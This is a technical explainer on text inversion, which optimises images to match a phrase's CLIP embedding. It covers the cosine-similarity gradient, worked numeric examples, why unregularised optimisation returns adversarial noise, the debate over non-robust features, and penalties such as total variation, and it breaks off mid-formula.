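# Visualising what CLIP-type models associate with a phrase by optimising an image to match its text embedding

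## Background: models that score images against text, and pictures made by optimisation

Text inversion is a method for finding out what an image-text model associates with a phrase. A program starts from an image of random noise and changes its pixels in small steps, each meant to raise the model's score for how well the image matches the phrase. The final picture, called the optimised image, should show something of what the model has learned to connect with those words. Most of this work examines CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI released in January 2021. CLIP scores how well an image and a text match but cannot generate images itself, so the pictures come from optimising pixels against its score.

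### How CLIP scores an image against a text

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Image and text embeddings have the same number of entries, so we can picture both as arrows in a space with one dimension per entry and measure the angle between them. A model with this layout is called a joint embedding model.

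The score is the cosine of that angle, the cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow u. The result depends only on the arrows' directions, not their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

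Nobody assigned the directions by hand. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both encoders together, from scratch, on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of pairs and scores every image in it against every text. With three pairs the result would look like this (the numbers are invented, though CLIP's scores do tend to be about this low):

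| | "a dog on a beach" | "a bowl of soup" | "a city at night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Photo of soup | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Photo of a skyline | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal. Training adjusts the encoders so that each diagonal entry beats the rest of its row and its column. If sᵢⱼ is the score of image i with text j, the loss for image i is

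−log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

This is the usual loss for a multiple-choice question in which the texts are the possible answers. A matching term treats each text as the question and the images as the answers, and training lowers the average of the two. Training also adjusts τ, which ends up near 0.01 in the released models, so small gaps in similarity produce large odds. For the dog photo, the right caption's lead of 0.15 over the nearest wrong one becomes odds of e¹⁵, or about three million, to one. The real batches held 32,768 pairs, so the model had to pick out each image's caption from among 32,767 wrong ones.

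A model trained this way can sort images into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognise. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, gives the example of telling dogs from cats by scoring each photo against "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and choosing the description with the higher score.

### Models of this kind in 2026

*When Does Sharing Work?* (November 2026), which extends a CLIP-type model to video and audio, still describes training two encoders on noisy image-text pairs as the dominant approach to general-purpose visual representations. CLIP's successors mostly keep the two encoders and change the data, the loss or the size. OpenCLIP scales the same training to billions of pairs, according to the overview in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026). SigLIP changes the loss by treating each cell of the score table as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the image and text belong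 together, rather than treating each row as one multiple-choice question.

SigLIP 2, from Google DeepMind, keeps that loss and adds others, including one for writing captions and one for predicting hidden parts of an image. In *SigLIP 2* (2025), Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues drew their training data from a collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion texts in 109 languages, though 90 per cent of the pairs they used came from English web pages. They report that SigLIP 2 correctly labels 78.2 per cent of the photos in ImageNet, a standard test collection with 1000 categories, against 68.3 per cent for an OpenAI CLIP model of the same type and input resolution. Neither model was trained on the task. Newer families include the *Perception Encoder* (2025) and *TIPSv2* (2026), whose largest image encoder has 1.1 billion parameters. OpenAI's 2021 weights are still in use, and *A Strong Baseline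 for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (October 2026) compares them with SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2.

CLIP-type models can perform differently on the same task. *TRACE* (2026) reports that, on a task with abstract silhouettes, the larger SigLIP model ranked the right answer first 39 per cent of the time, more than double the rate of OpenAI's smaller CLIP. The two models differ in loss, training data and how finely they divide the image, and the experiments could not show which of these differences mattered. An optimised image is therefore evidence about one set of weights, and a claim about CLIP-type models in general requires repeating the optimisation on several models.

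Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E are trained to output pictures, whereas an image encoder outputs only an embedding. Many generators use CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt, so people who build them have a reason to care what CLIP associates with a phrase. But a picture from Stable Diffusion also reflects what the rest of the system learned, so it is a poor guide to CLIP alone.

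### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation, which runs a recognition network in reverse, is more than a decade older than CLIP. It changes the image while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas ordinary training changes the weights. The image is changed by gradient ascent. For every pixel, the program computes how much the network's response would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Together, these numbers form the gradient. The program then shifts the image a little in the gradient's direction and repeats the process.

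Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, called it activation maximisation. They wanted to know what a single unit deep inside a network responds to, so they searched for the image x, of fixed overall length ρ, that makes the unit's activation h(x) as large as possible:

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

They began with random pixels and, after each step, rescaled the image, treated as a vector, to the average length of the real examples, so that the search couldn't succeed by making every pixel larger. Their networks were small by later standards and worked on 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images. Most runs from nine random starts produced roughly the same pattern. This surprised them because the mathematics doesn't guarantee a single peak, and they acknowledged that they might have been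 lucky.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, moved from hidden units to whole categories. Their network had learned from 1.2 million photos to sort images into the 1000 ImageNet classes, and they searched for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the network's score for class c and the second term penalises extreme pixel values. They used the raw score and not the probability that the network computes from it. An image can gain probability for "goose" merely by pushing down the scores of the other 999 classes, without looking any more like a goose, and when they tried this the pictures were indeed worse.

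The technique became famous in 2015 as DeepDream. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described turning random noise into an image of a banana. They reported that the search does not work very well unless the image is also constrained to share some statistics with natural images, such as neighbouring pixels having related values. Their dumbbell example is still one of the best arguments for the method. The images they generated of dumbbells included muscular arms, and they suggested that the training photos may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

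In the dumbbell case, the highest-scoring training photos would also contain arms, but they would not show whether the arms contributed to the score or just happened to be there. If the search produces an arm from noise, it is reasonable to suspect that the arm raised the score. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued more generally in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation can separate what causes a response from what only accompanies the cause. They also catalogued the possible targets (one neuron, a channel of neurons that apply the same filter at every position, a layer, a class) and the constraints that researchers had used to keep noise out of the pictures. I would not rely too heavily on the causal argument, though, because those constraints also affect what appears.

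### From a fixed list of classes to any phrase

With a classifier, the list of things one can ask for closes when training ends. The network that Simonyan and colleagues used had 1000 outputs, and it offers no way to ask about a thousand-and-first category. Its last layer stores one list of weights per class, and a class's score is essentially the dot product of those weights with the features of the image. In CLIP, the text encoder produces such a list on demand, for whatever text it receives. Text inversion is thus class visualisation with a sentence in the place of the class:

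maximise cos(V(x), T(p)) over all images x

V is the image encoder, T the text encoder and p the phrase. The program computes T(p) once and then changes only the image. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) used this objective in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, adding penalty terms and random changes to the image. Their phrases include "A worried person", "The self concept", the names of film actors and a panda mixing chemicals. They did the study partly because OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so outsiders have to infer its contents from the model.

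Being able to visualise any phrase makes some results hard to check. Anyone who visualises the class "goose" can compare the result with a thousand labelled photos of geese, but there is no such collection for "The self concept", and it is hard to say what a wrong picture of it would look like.

### The first uses on CLIP, and two kinds of search

Within weeks of CLIP's release, researchers applied feature visualisation to its individual neurons. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021) reported neurons that respond to one subject in several forms. The best known responds to photos of spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and images of the written word "spider". OpenAI's summary describes most neurons in the version of CLIP studied as readily interpretable, but also reports troubling associations, such as a "Middle East" neuron that is also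 associated with terrorism. This work optimised images to activate parts of the network rather than to match phrases.

Artists worked directly from phrases. Charlie Snell recounts in *Alien Dreams* (2021), a blog post on the art scene that grew up around CLIP, that they took about a day to make the model guide image generators. Within a couple of weeks Ryan Murdock, who posts as @advadnoun, had released the Big Sleep, which pairs CLIP with the generator BigGAN. Around April, Murdock and the artist known as @RiversHaveWings began pairing CLIP with a newer generator, VQGAN. Stochastic Labs, which hosted Murdock as a resident, credits him with originating that combination.

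These tools do not change pixels directly. A generator G is a network that has learned from many real images to turn a list of numbers z into a picture, and the program searches over z:

maximise cos(V(G(z)), T(p)) over all z

CLIP steers the search, but only among pictures that the generator G can produce, and G's training has already given those pictures plausible textures, lighting and objects. If the phrase is "a sunset", the glow on the clouds may come more from BigGAN than from CLIP.

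The generator shapes these pictures as well as CLIP. Snell writes of the Big Sleep that "we are literally seeing how CLIP interprets words", but the same post reports that when artists swapped BigGAN for VQGAN and kept the rest of the method much the same, the pictures changed from painterly to something closer to sculpture. The post also describes an effect that does reveal an association in CLIP. With VQGAN in place, adding "rendered in unreal engine" (the name of a video game engine) to the phrase made the pictures look far more realistic, even though the generator stayed the same. A single picture doesn't show which features come from CLIP and which come from the generator. Olah and colleagues had warned in 2017 that a learned model of natural images gives the most realistic results, but may leave it unclear what came from the network under study.

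CLIPDraw, another tool from 2021, falls between the two kinds of search. It adjusts the position, width and colour of a set of brush strokes until CLIP scores the drawing highly. It has no trained generator to supply information about what a sunset looks like, but building the image from strokes rules out fine-grained noise and makes everything look like a drawing.

Optimising the pixels directly removes even that restriction. Apart from any constraints the experimenter adds, only CLIP's score then shapes the picture, which makes this the more direct test of the model. But CLIP was trained by comparing images and captions from the web, so its training did not determine how it should score the vast number of pixel arrays that no camera or artist would produce. A search that starts from noise begins among these arrays.

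## The optimisation loop, and why its plain form returns noise

In its plainest form, text inversion is a short loop around the image encoder, and a program repeats it a hundred to a thousand times. Suppose the phrase is "a bowl of soup" and the encoder accepts pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. With one number each for red, green and blue at every pixel, a picture is a list of 150,528 numbers. The program first fills this list with random values. (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, started from grey with a little noise on it, which serves the same purpose.) It then runs the phrase through the text encoder once and stores the resulting embedding, scaled to length 1, as the target t. Each turn of the loop has five steps:

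1. Run the current image through the image encoder, which outputs an embedding e.
2. Compute s, the cosine similarity of e and t.
3. Work backwards from s through the encoder's layers to find the gradient, which has one entry for each of the 150,528 numbers.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Bring any value that has left the permitted range back into it.

The last step matters because the optimisation could otherwise make pixels darker than black. The simplest method is to set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) instead computes each pixel value as ½ + ½ tanh(u) and optimises u. Since tanh(u) is always between −1 and 1, the pixel value is always between 0 and 1.

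Step 3 rests on the chain rule. A small change in the pixels changes the embedding, and the change in the embedding changes the score, so the program multiplies the two effects:

∇ₓs = Jᵀ ∇ₑs

Here ∇ₑs is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding. J is a table with one row per embedding entry and one column per pixel value, and each cell holds the rate at which that entry changes with that pixel value. For an embedding of 512 entries, J would have about 77 million cells. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes the product without writing out the table.

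### The gradient of the cosine

The factor ∇ₑs has a simple formula. Because t has length 1, the score is

s = (e · t) / |e|

When e changes, so do the top and the bottom of this fraction. The gradient of e · t is t, and the gradient of |e| is e/|e|. The quotient rule therefore gives

∇ₑs = t/|e| − (e · t) e/|e|³

and, since e · t equals s|e|, this simplifies to

∇ₑs = (t − s·e/|e|) / |e|

The term s·e/|e| is the part of t that lies along e. Subtracting it leaves only the part at right angles to e, so the gradient points in the direction that turns the embedding towards the target, as expected for a score that ignores length.

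The gradient's length is √(1 − s²)/|e|. *OrthoRank* (2025), a paper on making language models faster, derives the same formula. The gradient is therefore longest when the two arrows are at right angles and shrinks as they line up. For CLIP it shrinks only mildly, because CLIP's scores are low. √(1 − s²) is 0.99 at a score of 0.15 and still 0.75 at a score of 0.66.

The |e| in the denominator also makes a longer embedding turn more slowly. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) proves that a gradient step on the cosine can only lengthen an embedding, because the step is at right angles to it and the new embedding is the hypotenuse of the resulting triangle. The proof assumes that the step acts on the embedding itself. In text inversion the step acts on the pixels, and the resulting change in the embedding depends on the encoder, so a real run could also shorten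 it.

### A four-pixel example

A picture with four grey pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Let the pixels be x = (1, 2, 2, 2), and let the encoder add the first two and the last two, so that e = (3, 4), which has length 5. The target is t = (1, 0). The score is then 3/5 = 0.6, and the formula gives

∇ₑs = ((1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8)) / 5 = (0.128, −0.096)

Pixels 1 and 2 both feed the first entry of the embedding, so each receives 0.128. Pixels 3 and 4 feed the second, so each receives −0.096. The pixel gradient is therefore (0.128, 0.128, −0.096, −0.096), which means the score rises if the first pair gets brighter and the second pair darker. Multiplying the gradient by a step size of 5 and adding it to the image gives the second row of the table, and repeating this gives the remaining rows.

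| Steps taken | Pixels | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2, 2, 2) | (3, 4) | 0.600 |
| 1 | (1.64, 2.64, 1.52, 1.52) | (4.28, 3.04) | 0.815 |
| 2 | (1.96, 2.96, 1.07, 1.07) | (4.92, 2.14) | 0.917 |
| 3 | (2.11, 3.11, 0.73, 0.73) | (5.22, 1.46) | 0.963 |

The gradient gives the slope only at the current image. If the slope had stayed constant, the first step would have raised the score to 0.856, but the score reached only 0.815. A much larger step overshoots. With a step size of 100, the score reaches 0.883, which is lower than after three small steps, and pixels 3 and 4 fall to −7.6. The program therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

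In the table, pixel 2 starts out brighter than pixel 1 by exactly 1, and it still is after three steps. The encoder only adds the two pixels, so the difference between them doesn't affect the score and the gradient doesn't change it. A real encoder that turns 150,528 numbers into 512 has at least 150,016 independent directions in which an image can change slightly without changing its embedding, to a first approximation. Whatever the starting noise contributed in those directions tends to stay in the picture.

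### High scores from noise

When CLIP's image encoder replaces the four-pixel one, the loop still raises the score, but it doesn't produce a picture of soup. According to Fort and Whitaker, plain pixel optimisation typically produces an image that matches the target almost perfectly but looks like meaningless noise. Croce and colleagues also obtained mainly noise from ordinary CLIP models, but not from encoders they had trained further to resist small pixel changes.

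Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that would match the titles of ten famous artworks at once, among them the *Mona Lisa*, *Guernica* and *The Starry Night*. Starting from random pixels, they repeatedly raised whichever of the ten scores was lowest. The optimised image scored 0.54 or 0.55 on all ten titles, although people can't recognise any of the artworks in it. The real artworks score between 0.27 and 0.33 against their own titles, which is normal for a well-matched pair in CLIP, and random noise scores between 0.12 and 0.18. They also tested the caption "Random noise image". Real noise scored 0.28 and the optimised image 0.24, which is less than half its score for the *Mona Lisa*.

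*FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built on this work. Plain gradient descent produced the same noise-like artefacts, but with extra terms in the loss, the optimised images reached an average score of about 0.66. Converting these images to greyscale lowered their scores so sharply that the drop could be used to detect manipulated images with 91 per cent accuracy.

The plain loop returns noise partly because its loss contains only s, with no term for edges, shading or a plausible bowl. If a good photo of soup scores 0.30 and a noise image scores 0.50, as might happen, the search favours the noise. Kazemi and colleagues, like most people who use this method, therefore add penalties and random changes to the image to keep it from degenerating.

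A second search by Freiberger and colleagues supports this. It was limited to pictures that a trained image decoder can output, and it scored only 0.32 to 0.38 on the same ten titles. It also used a different search method, so the decoder may not account for the whole difference. Still, natural-looking pictures do not seem to reach the highest scores.

CLIP gives low scores to random noise, so it is not obvious why some noise scores higher than any photo.

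### Many small changes add up

Researchers usually call a pixel pattern adversarial if it raises the score without looking to a person like the thing the phrase describes. They first found such patterns in classifiers, where a change too small to notice can make a network mislabel a photo. The altered photo is called an adversarial example.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to simple arithmetic. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x. Adding a change η to the image changes the score by w · η. If no value may change by more than ε, the best strategy is to raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative weight by ε. With n values and an average weight of size m, the score rises by

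ε · m · n

The limit ε stays the same however large the image is, but the total change in the score grows with n. In an invented example for an image of CLIP's size, every weight has size 0.001 and ε is 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Changing one value from black to full brightness changes the score by 0.001, while moving all 150,528 values by one step, each in the right direction, changes it by 0.59.

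If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel out. The typical total then grows with the square root of n and is about 0.0015 in this example. The two patterns would look equally random to a person, but one has almost 400 times the effect of the other. CLIP can therefore give low scores to random noise and high scores to optimised noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues also gave a case in which the most damaging change to an image can be calculated exactly. They trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, which it did with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. When they changed every pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range in the most damaging direction, the error rate rose to 99 per cent, though people could still read the digits. The pattern they used is mathematically the best way to make an image more like a 7 for this model, but Goodfellow and colleagues say that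 a person would not readily see any connection between it and 3s and 7s. Visualisation by optimisation therefore gives something close to noise even for a model too simple to contain a complicated concept.

Their further claim, that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly around a given image, has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight path from an image to its adversarial version. The networks consist of many linear pieces, and the path crossed many of them, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues' claim implies that it should stay within one piece or close to it. This weakens the claim about single large steps but matters less for text inversion, where the program recomputes the gradient after every small step, so the slope only has to hold over a short distance.

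*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers another reason why the patterns look like noise. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons and interfere with each other. An attack can then raise one feature by pushing on many unrelated features that overlap with it inside the network. A mixture of so many unrelated features would have no visible theme. The paper presents superposition as at least one cause of adversarial examples, so the arithmetic above could also be a cause.

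CLIP has the same weakness. In January 2021, a week after OpenAI announced the model, Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* reported that small pixel changes could make CLIP assign a photo to almost any other class, usually in fewer than 100 gradient steps. In Fort's follow-up post, *Pixels still beat text*, a sticker reading "BIRD" made CLIP classify a photo of a dog as a bird, and a change to the photo's pixels then made CLIP classify it as a frog.

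Fort and Whitaker wrote in 2025 that no solution to this weakness had emerged for large models. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) is an attempt to reduce it by training the image encoder further.

Fort altered an airplane photo so that the model classified it as "frog", and found that the model also classified it as "toad" when he changed the list of labels. Another airplane photo, altered to match "deer", also matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". The effect was weaker for such roundabout descriptions, but Fort concluded that the model does match the altered image to the broad concept.

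That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The text encoder gives "frog" and "toad" similar embeddings, so any change that moves an image's embedding towards one will usually move it towards the other too. This would happen whether the pixel pattern contained something typical of frogs or exploited an accident in the weights, so the test does little to distinguish the two.

### Hidden features or defects?

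It matters which of those two explanations is right when the images are used to study a model. If the noise is an accident, removing it loses no information about the model. If it contains patterns that the model uses on real photos, a clean picture leaves out part of what the model has learned.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued for the second possibility. They define a feature as any function f that computes a number from an image. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

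E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an opponent has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps a classifier, but a tiny change to the pixels can erase or reverse it. A faint texture that happens to be more common in dog photos could help as much as floppy ears, which such a change would presumably leave intact.

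To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. For each photo, they picked a wrong class, added a small adversarial pattern that made an ordinary network assign the photo to that class, and relabelled the photo to match. A photo of a cat with a faint pattern might now be labelled "deer". They trained a new network on these photos alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones, where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

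| Training set | Accuracy on normal test photos |
|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 photos | 95.3% |
| Adversarial patterns, wrong class picked at random | 63.3% |
| Adversarial patterns, same wrong class for every photo of a kind | 43.7% |

If every cat in the training set is labelled "deer", a network that learns from visible content will call real cats deer and get almost everything wrong. In the last row, the new network was right 43.7 per cent of the time, so it must have learned from the patterns, and whatever it learned must also occur in unaltered photos.

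Another of their experiments is close to image inversion. They changed the pixels of one photo until an ordinary network's internal representation of it matched that of a second, unrelated photo. The result still looked more like the first. Even so, a network trained on such images, each with the label of its second photo, classified normal photos well, so the images contained information about the second photos that people can't see.

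Ilyas and colleagues also concluded that methods that make explanations look natural hide predictive features that the model uses, so an explanation cannot be both readable and faithful as long as the model relies on such features. They acknowledged that adversarial examples may have other causes, and cited work by Preetum Nakkiran, who had constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful.

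Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a feature can help with one kind of training and be nearly worthless for another. They took images like those made by Ilyas and colleagues, which contained only a classifier's non-robust features, and trained networks on them using methods that need no labels. One method was contrastive learning, done here by matching two altered copies of the same image. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network reached only 43 per cent of the accuracy that the method achieved with normal photos, compared with 79 per cent for images made with robust features. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

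CLIP also learns by contrast, although between images and captions, so the patterns that a classifier relies on may be of little use to CLIP. But Li and colleagues got their patterns from classifiers, and CLIP could have its own shortcuts, suited to matching web images with their captions. A search that optimises CLIP's score would find those. The results from Li and colleagues are evidence against the idea that the noise reveals something general about photos of soup, but it may still reveal something about how CLIP recognises them.

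*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a position between the two. It argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur together with meaningful ones, such as a bit of texture along the edge of an ear, while others respond to quirks of the dataset unrelated to anything a person would recognise. On this view, some of the noise would make sense if seen alongside the meaningful patterns it usually accompanies.

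The best attempt to measure the mixture is *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026). They reasoned that a defect should belong to one set of weights, whereas a feature of the data should affect any network that learned from that data. So they trained four more copies of each network from different random starts and checked whether an adversarial example also changed the copies' answers. With very small pixel changes, a sizeable share of the examples fooled only the original network. Above a certain size of change, most of them affected the copies too. Apparently, defects can be exploited with smaller changes, but they offer little more once the search can make larger ones.

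Crawford and colleagues then applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to the altered images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95 per cent of the time, but examples built not to work on other networks returned to their true label 86 per cent of the time. Random changes like these, which experimenters also use in text inversion, should therefore remove many of the defects but leave many of the non-robust features.

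Text inversion starts from noise and lets each pixel take any value in its range, so these results suggest that much of the noise it returns comes from patterns that also occur in real images. This extrapolates from small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on photos of house numbers. If it holds for CLIP, the noise partly reflects what the model associates with the phrase, in a form people can't read, and cleaning it up will probably remove some of that information along with the defects.

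### How far a nearly invisible change can move CLIP

In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (August 2026), Asperti measured CLIP's sensitivity directly. Asperti had noticed that the human and AI-generated works in a mixed collection of paintings largely separated along the first two principal components of their embeddings. The first component is the direction along which the embeddings vary most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation. Principal component analysis uses no information about which paintings are AI-generated.

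To find out what visual property lay behind this, Asperti optimised images. The search started from an AI-generated painting x₀ and looked for a small change δ that would shift the painting along the first direction, v₁. Its position in that direction is

p₁(x) = (f(x) − μ) · v₁

where f(x) is the painting's embedding scaled to length 1 and μ is the average embedding of the collection. Two devices kept the change discreet. Each pixel value could move by at most ε, because the program computed its change as ε tanh(u), and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels discouraged graininess. Asperti gives the results for four paintings, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

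| Painting | Largest pixel change | Distance moved in the plane of the two directions | Position along the first direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 | 0.044 | 0.47 | from 0.03 to 0.43 |
| 729 | 0.049 | 0.43 | from −0.11 to 0.28 |
| 758 | 0.046 | 0.30 | from −0.45 to −0.14 |
| 354 | 0.049 | 0.21 | from −0.36 to −0.15 |

A change of 0.049 is about 12 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Asperti describes the altered paintings as almost indistinguishable from the originals.

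The distances are easier to judge as cosine similarities. If an embedding of length 1 moves by a distance d, the cosine similarity between its old and new positions is at most 1 − d²/2, which is about 0.89 for painting 336. Asperti also converts the whole collection of AI-generated paintings to greyscale and finds an average similarity of 0.90 between the original and grey versions. So a barely noticeable change moved this painting's embedding at least as far as removing all the colour moves a typical painting's.

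The four paintings are not typical of the collection, though. Asperti reports that optimising through CLIP shifted all the AI-generated paintings by an average of only 0.079 along the first direction, with a standard deviation of 0.056. The runs in that part of the paper generally concentrated the changes around edges and textured areas and penalised fine detail more heavily, which may explain some of the difference. The table shows how large the shift can be in favourable cases, but the average better indicates what a tightly restricted search will usually achieve. Text inversion from noise has no such restrictions, so each value can move by up to 1, about twenty times as far as in the table.

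Asperti takes the result as evidence that CLIP relies on visual information that people don't notice, a view close to that of Ilyas and colleagues. The two directions carry information, since they separate human from AI-generated work, and most of the separation survives when Asperti shrinks the paintings to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarges them again. But an image can move along such a direction without gaining the features that normally go with it, just as Fort's airplane could move towards "toad" without containing anything typical of a toad. Shrinking and re-enlarging the altered paintings could test for this. If they kept their new positions, the changes probably imitate whatever separates the two groups. If they moved back, the changes more likely exploit a defect.

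The search that moved these four paintings included a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. At the strength Asperti used, the penalty made the changes smoother, but a viewer still could not see anything in them that would explain the shift.

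## Random transformations and penalties that favour recognisable images

The plain loop always scores the image in the same form, so an adversarial pattern only has to work for one exact arrangement of pixels. A common remedy is to score many altered versions instead. At each step, the program makes several copies of the image, shifts, rotates, rescales or recolours each one at random, and looks for a change that raises their average score. It usually also subtracts penalties for properties typical of noise, such as large jumps between neighbouring pixels. The objective that Kazemi and colleagues used has both parts:

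maximise (1/b) Σᵢ cos(V(Aᵢ(x)), T(p)) − α TV(x) − β‖x‖₁

Here b is the number of copies and Aᵢ is the random change made to copy i. The program draws new random changes at every step. The penalties are TV(x) and ‖x‖₁, and α and β set their strength.

### Why averaging removes noise

Kazemi and colleagues reason that if an image matches a phrase, altered copies of it should match too. For example, a slightly tilted picture of a bird still shows a bird. Many adversarial patterns stop matching the phrase when altered.

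Averaging the score over small shifts of the image favours broad shapes over fine patterns. Suppose part of the score is a weighted sum over a row of pixels, with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. A faint pattern that alternates in step with the weights raises the score at every pixel. Shifting the pattern by one pixel puts every bright spot on a negative weight, which lowers the score by as much as the pattern had raised it, so the average gain over the two positions is zero. If the weights are instead +1 across a stretch of ten pixels and 0 elsewhere, brightening those ten pixels also raises the score, but shifting the bright patch by one pixel loses only a tenth of the gain.

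In the earlier example, changing every pixel value by one brightness step raised the score by 0.59. If each random transformation completely scrambled which values have positive weights, the best pattern would gain only about 0.08 when the score is averaged over 32 copies, and about 0.008 over 3,400 copies. Because the program keeps drawing new transformations, a pattern has to work for more and more of them as the run goes on.

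Real transformations don't scramble the weights completely, and whatever they leave in place can still build up in the image. This includes recognisable shapes, but it can also include adversarial patterns that survive shifts and colour changes. Most of the ordinary adversarial patterns that Crawford and colleagues tested did survive them. Averaging over transformations makes noise less effective at improving the match with the text, but it doesn't guarantee a recognisable image.

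Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, examined how one transformation, adding noise to the image, affects the gradient. For an ordinary CLIP model, the gradient for a given text looked meaningless and showed a grid of blocks, because its encoder cuts the image into square patches. Averaging the gradient over copies of the image with different random noise weakened the blocks and made the gradient look somewhat more like the subject of the text.

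### Total variation and the L1 penalty

Total variation, or TV, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-In Inversion*, define it by comparing each pixel with its neighbours to the right, below and diagonally. For each direction, they square the differences, add them up and take the square root, and then they add the three results. A single row has only one direction, so the formula becomes

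TV(x) = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² )

The L1 penalty ignores neighbours and adds up the sizes of the pixel values:

‖x‖₁ = Σᵢ |xᵢ|

For the smooth row below, TV is √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.35. For the alternating row it is √(0.6² + 0.6² + 0.6²), or 1.04.

| Row | Pixels | TV | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| One sharp edge | (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8) | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| Alternating | (0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8) | 1.04 | 2.0 |

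The TV penalty is three times as large for the alternating row as for the smooth one. It is also larger for the row with a sharp edge than for the smooth row, even though that edge could be the outline of a bowl, so too strong a TV penalty blurs the picture. Fur, gravel and printed text have high TV penalties for the same reason. L1 is the same for all three rows because it ignores the order of the pixels. It pulls every value towards zero with equal force, so a value stays away from zero only if that improves the score or lowers TV by enough. Zero means black if the program stores pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average colour if it centres the scale on that colour.

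The penalties also change parts of the image that don't affect the cosine. In the earlier four-pixel example, TV would shrink the difference between pixels 1 and 2, which the cosine's gradient left unchanged. In a full-size image, TV reduces starting noise that would otherwise tend to remain.

Even a small weight penalises noise heavily. In *Knowledge Transfer Across Modalities with Natural Language Supervision*, Barbano, Molinaro and colleagues (2024) reused the method of Kazemi and colleagues with a TV weight of 0.005. Under the definition above, the penalty would be about 2.4 for an image of 224 by 224 independent random pixels, which is more than any cosine similarity could offset, and about 0.02 for an even fade from black to white.

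To further discourage fine detail, Asperti split the change to each painting into waves of different widths and penalised the narrowest ones.

### From classifiers to CLIP

Kazemi and colleagues took most of their method from *Plug-In Inversion*, which Ghiasi and colleagues developed for classifiers. Ghiasi and colleagues wanted a method that would work on almost any classifier without retuning. Penalties made this difficult because, according to them, the best weights vary greatly with the network's architecture and training data. One effective penalty compares the network's internal responses to the image with averages stored during training. Only networks with a particular kind of layer store these averages, and vision transformers, including many CLIP image encoders, do not.

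Their most important transformation, ColorShift, changes each of the three colour channels separately:

ColorShift(x) = σx − μ

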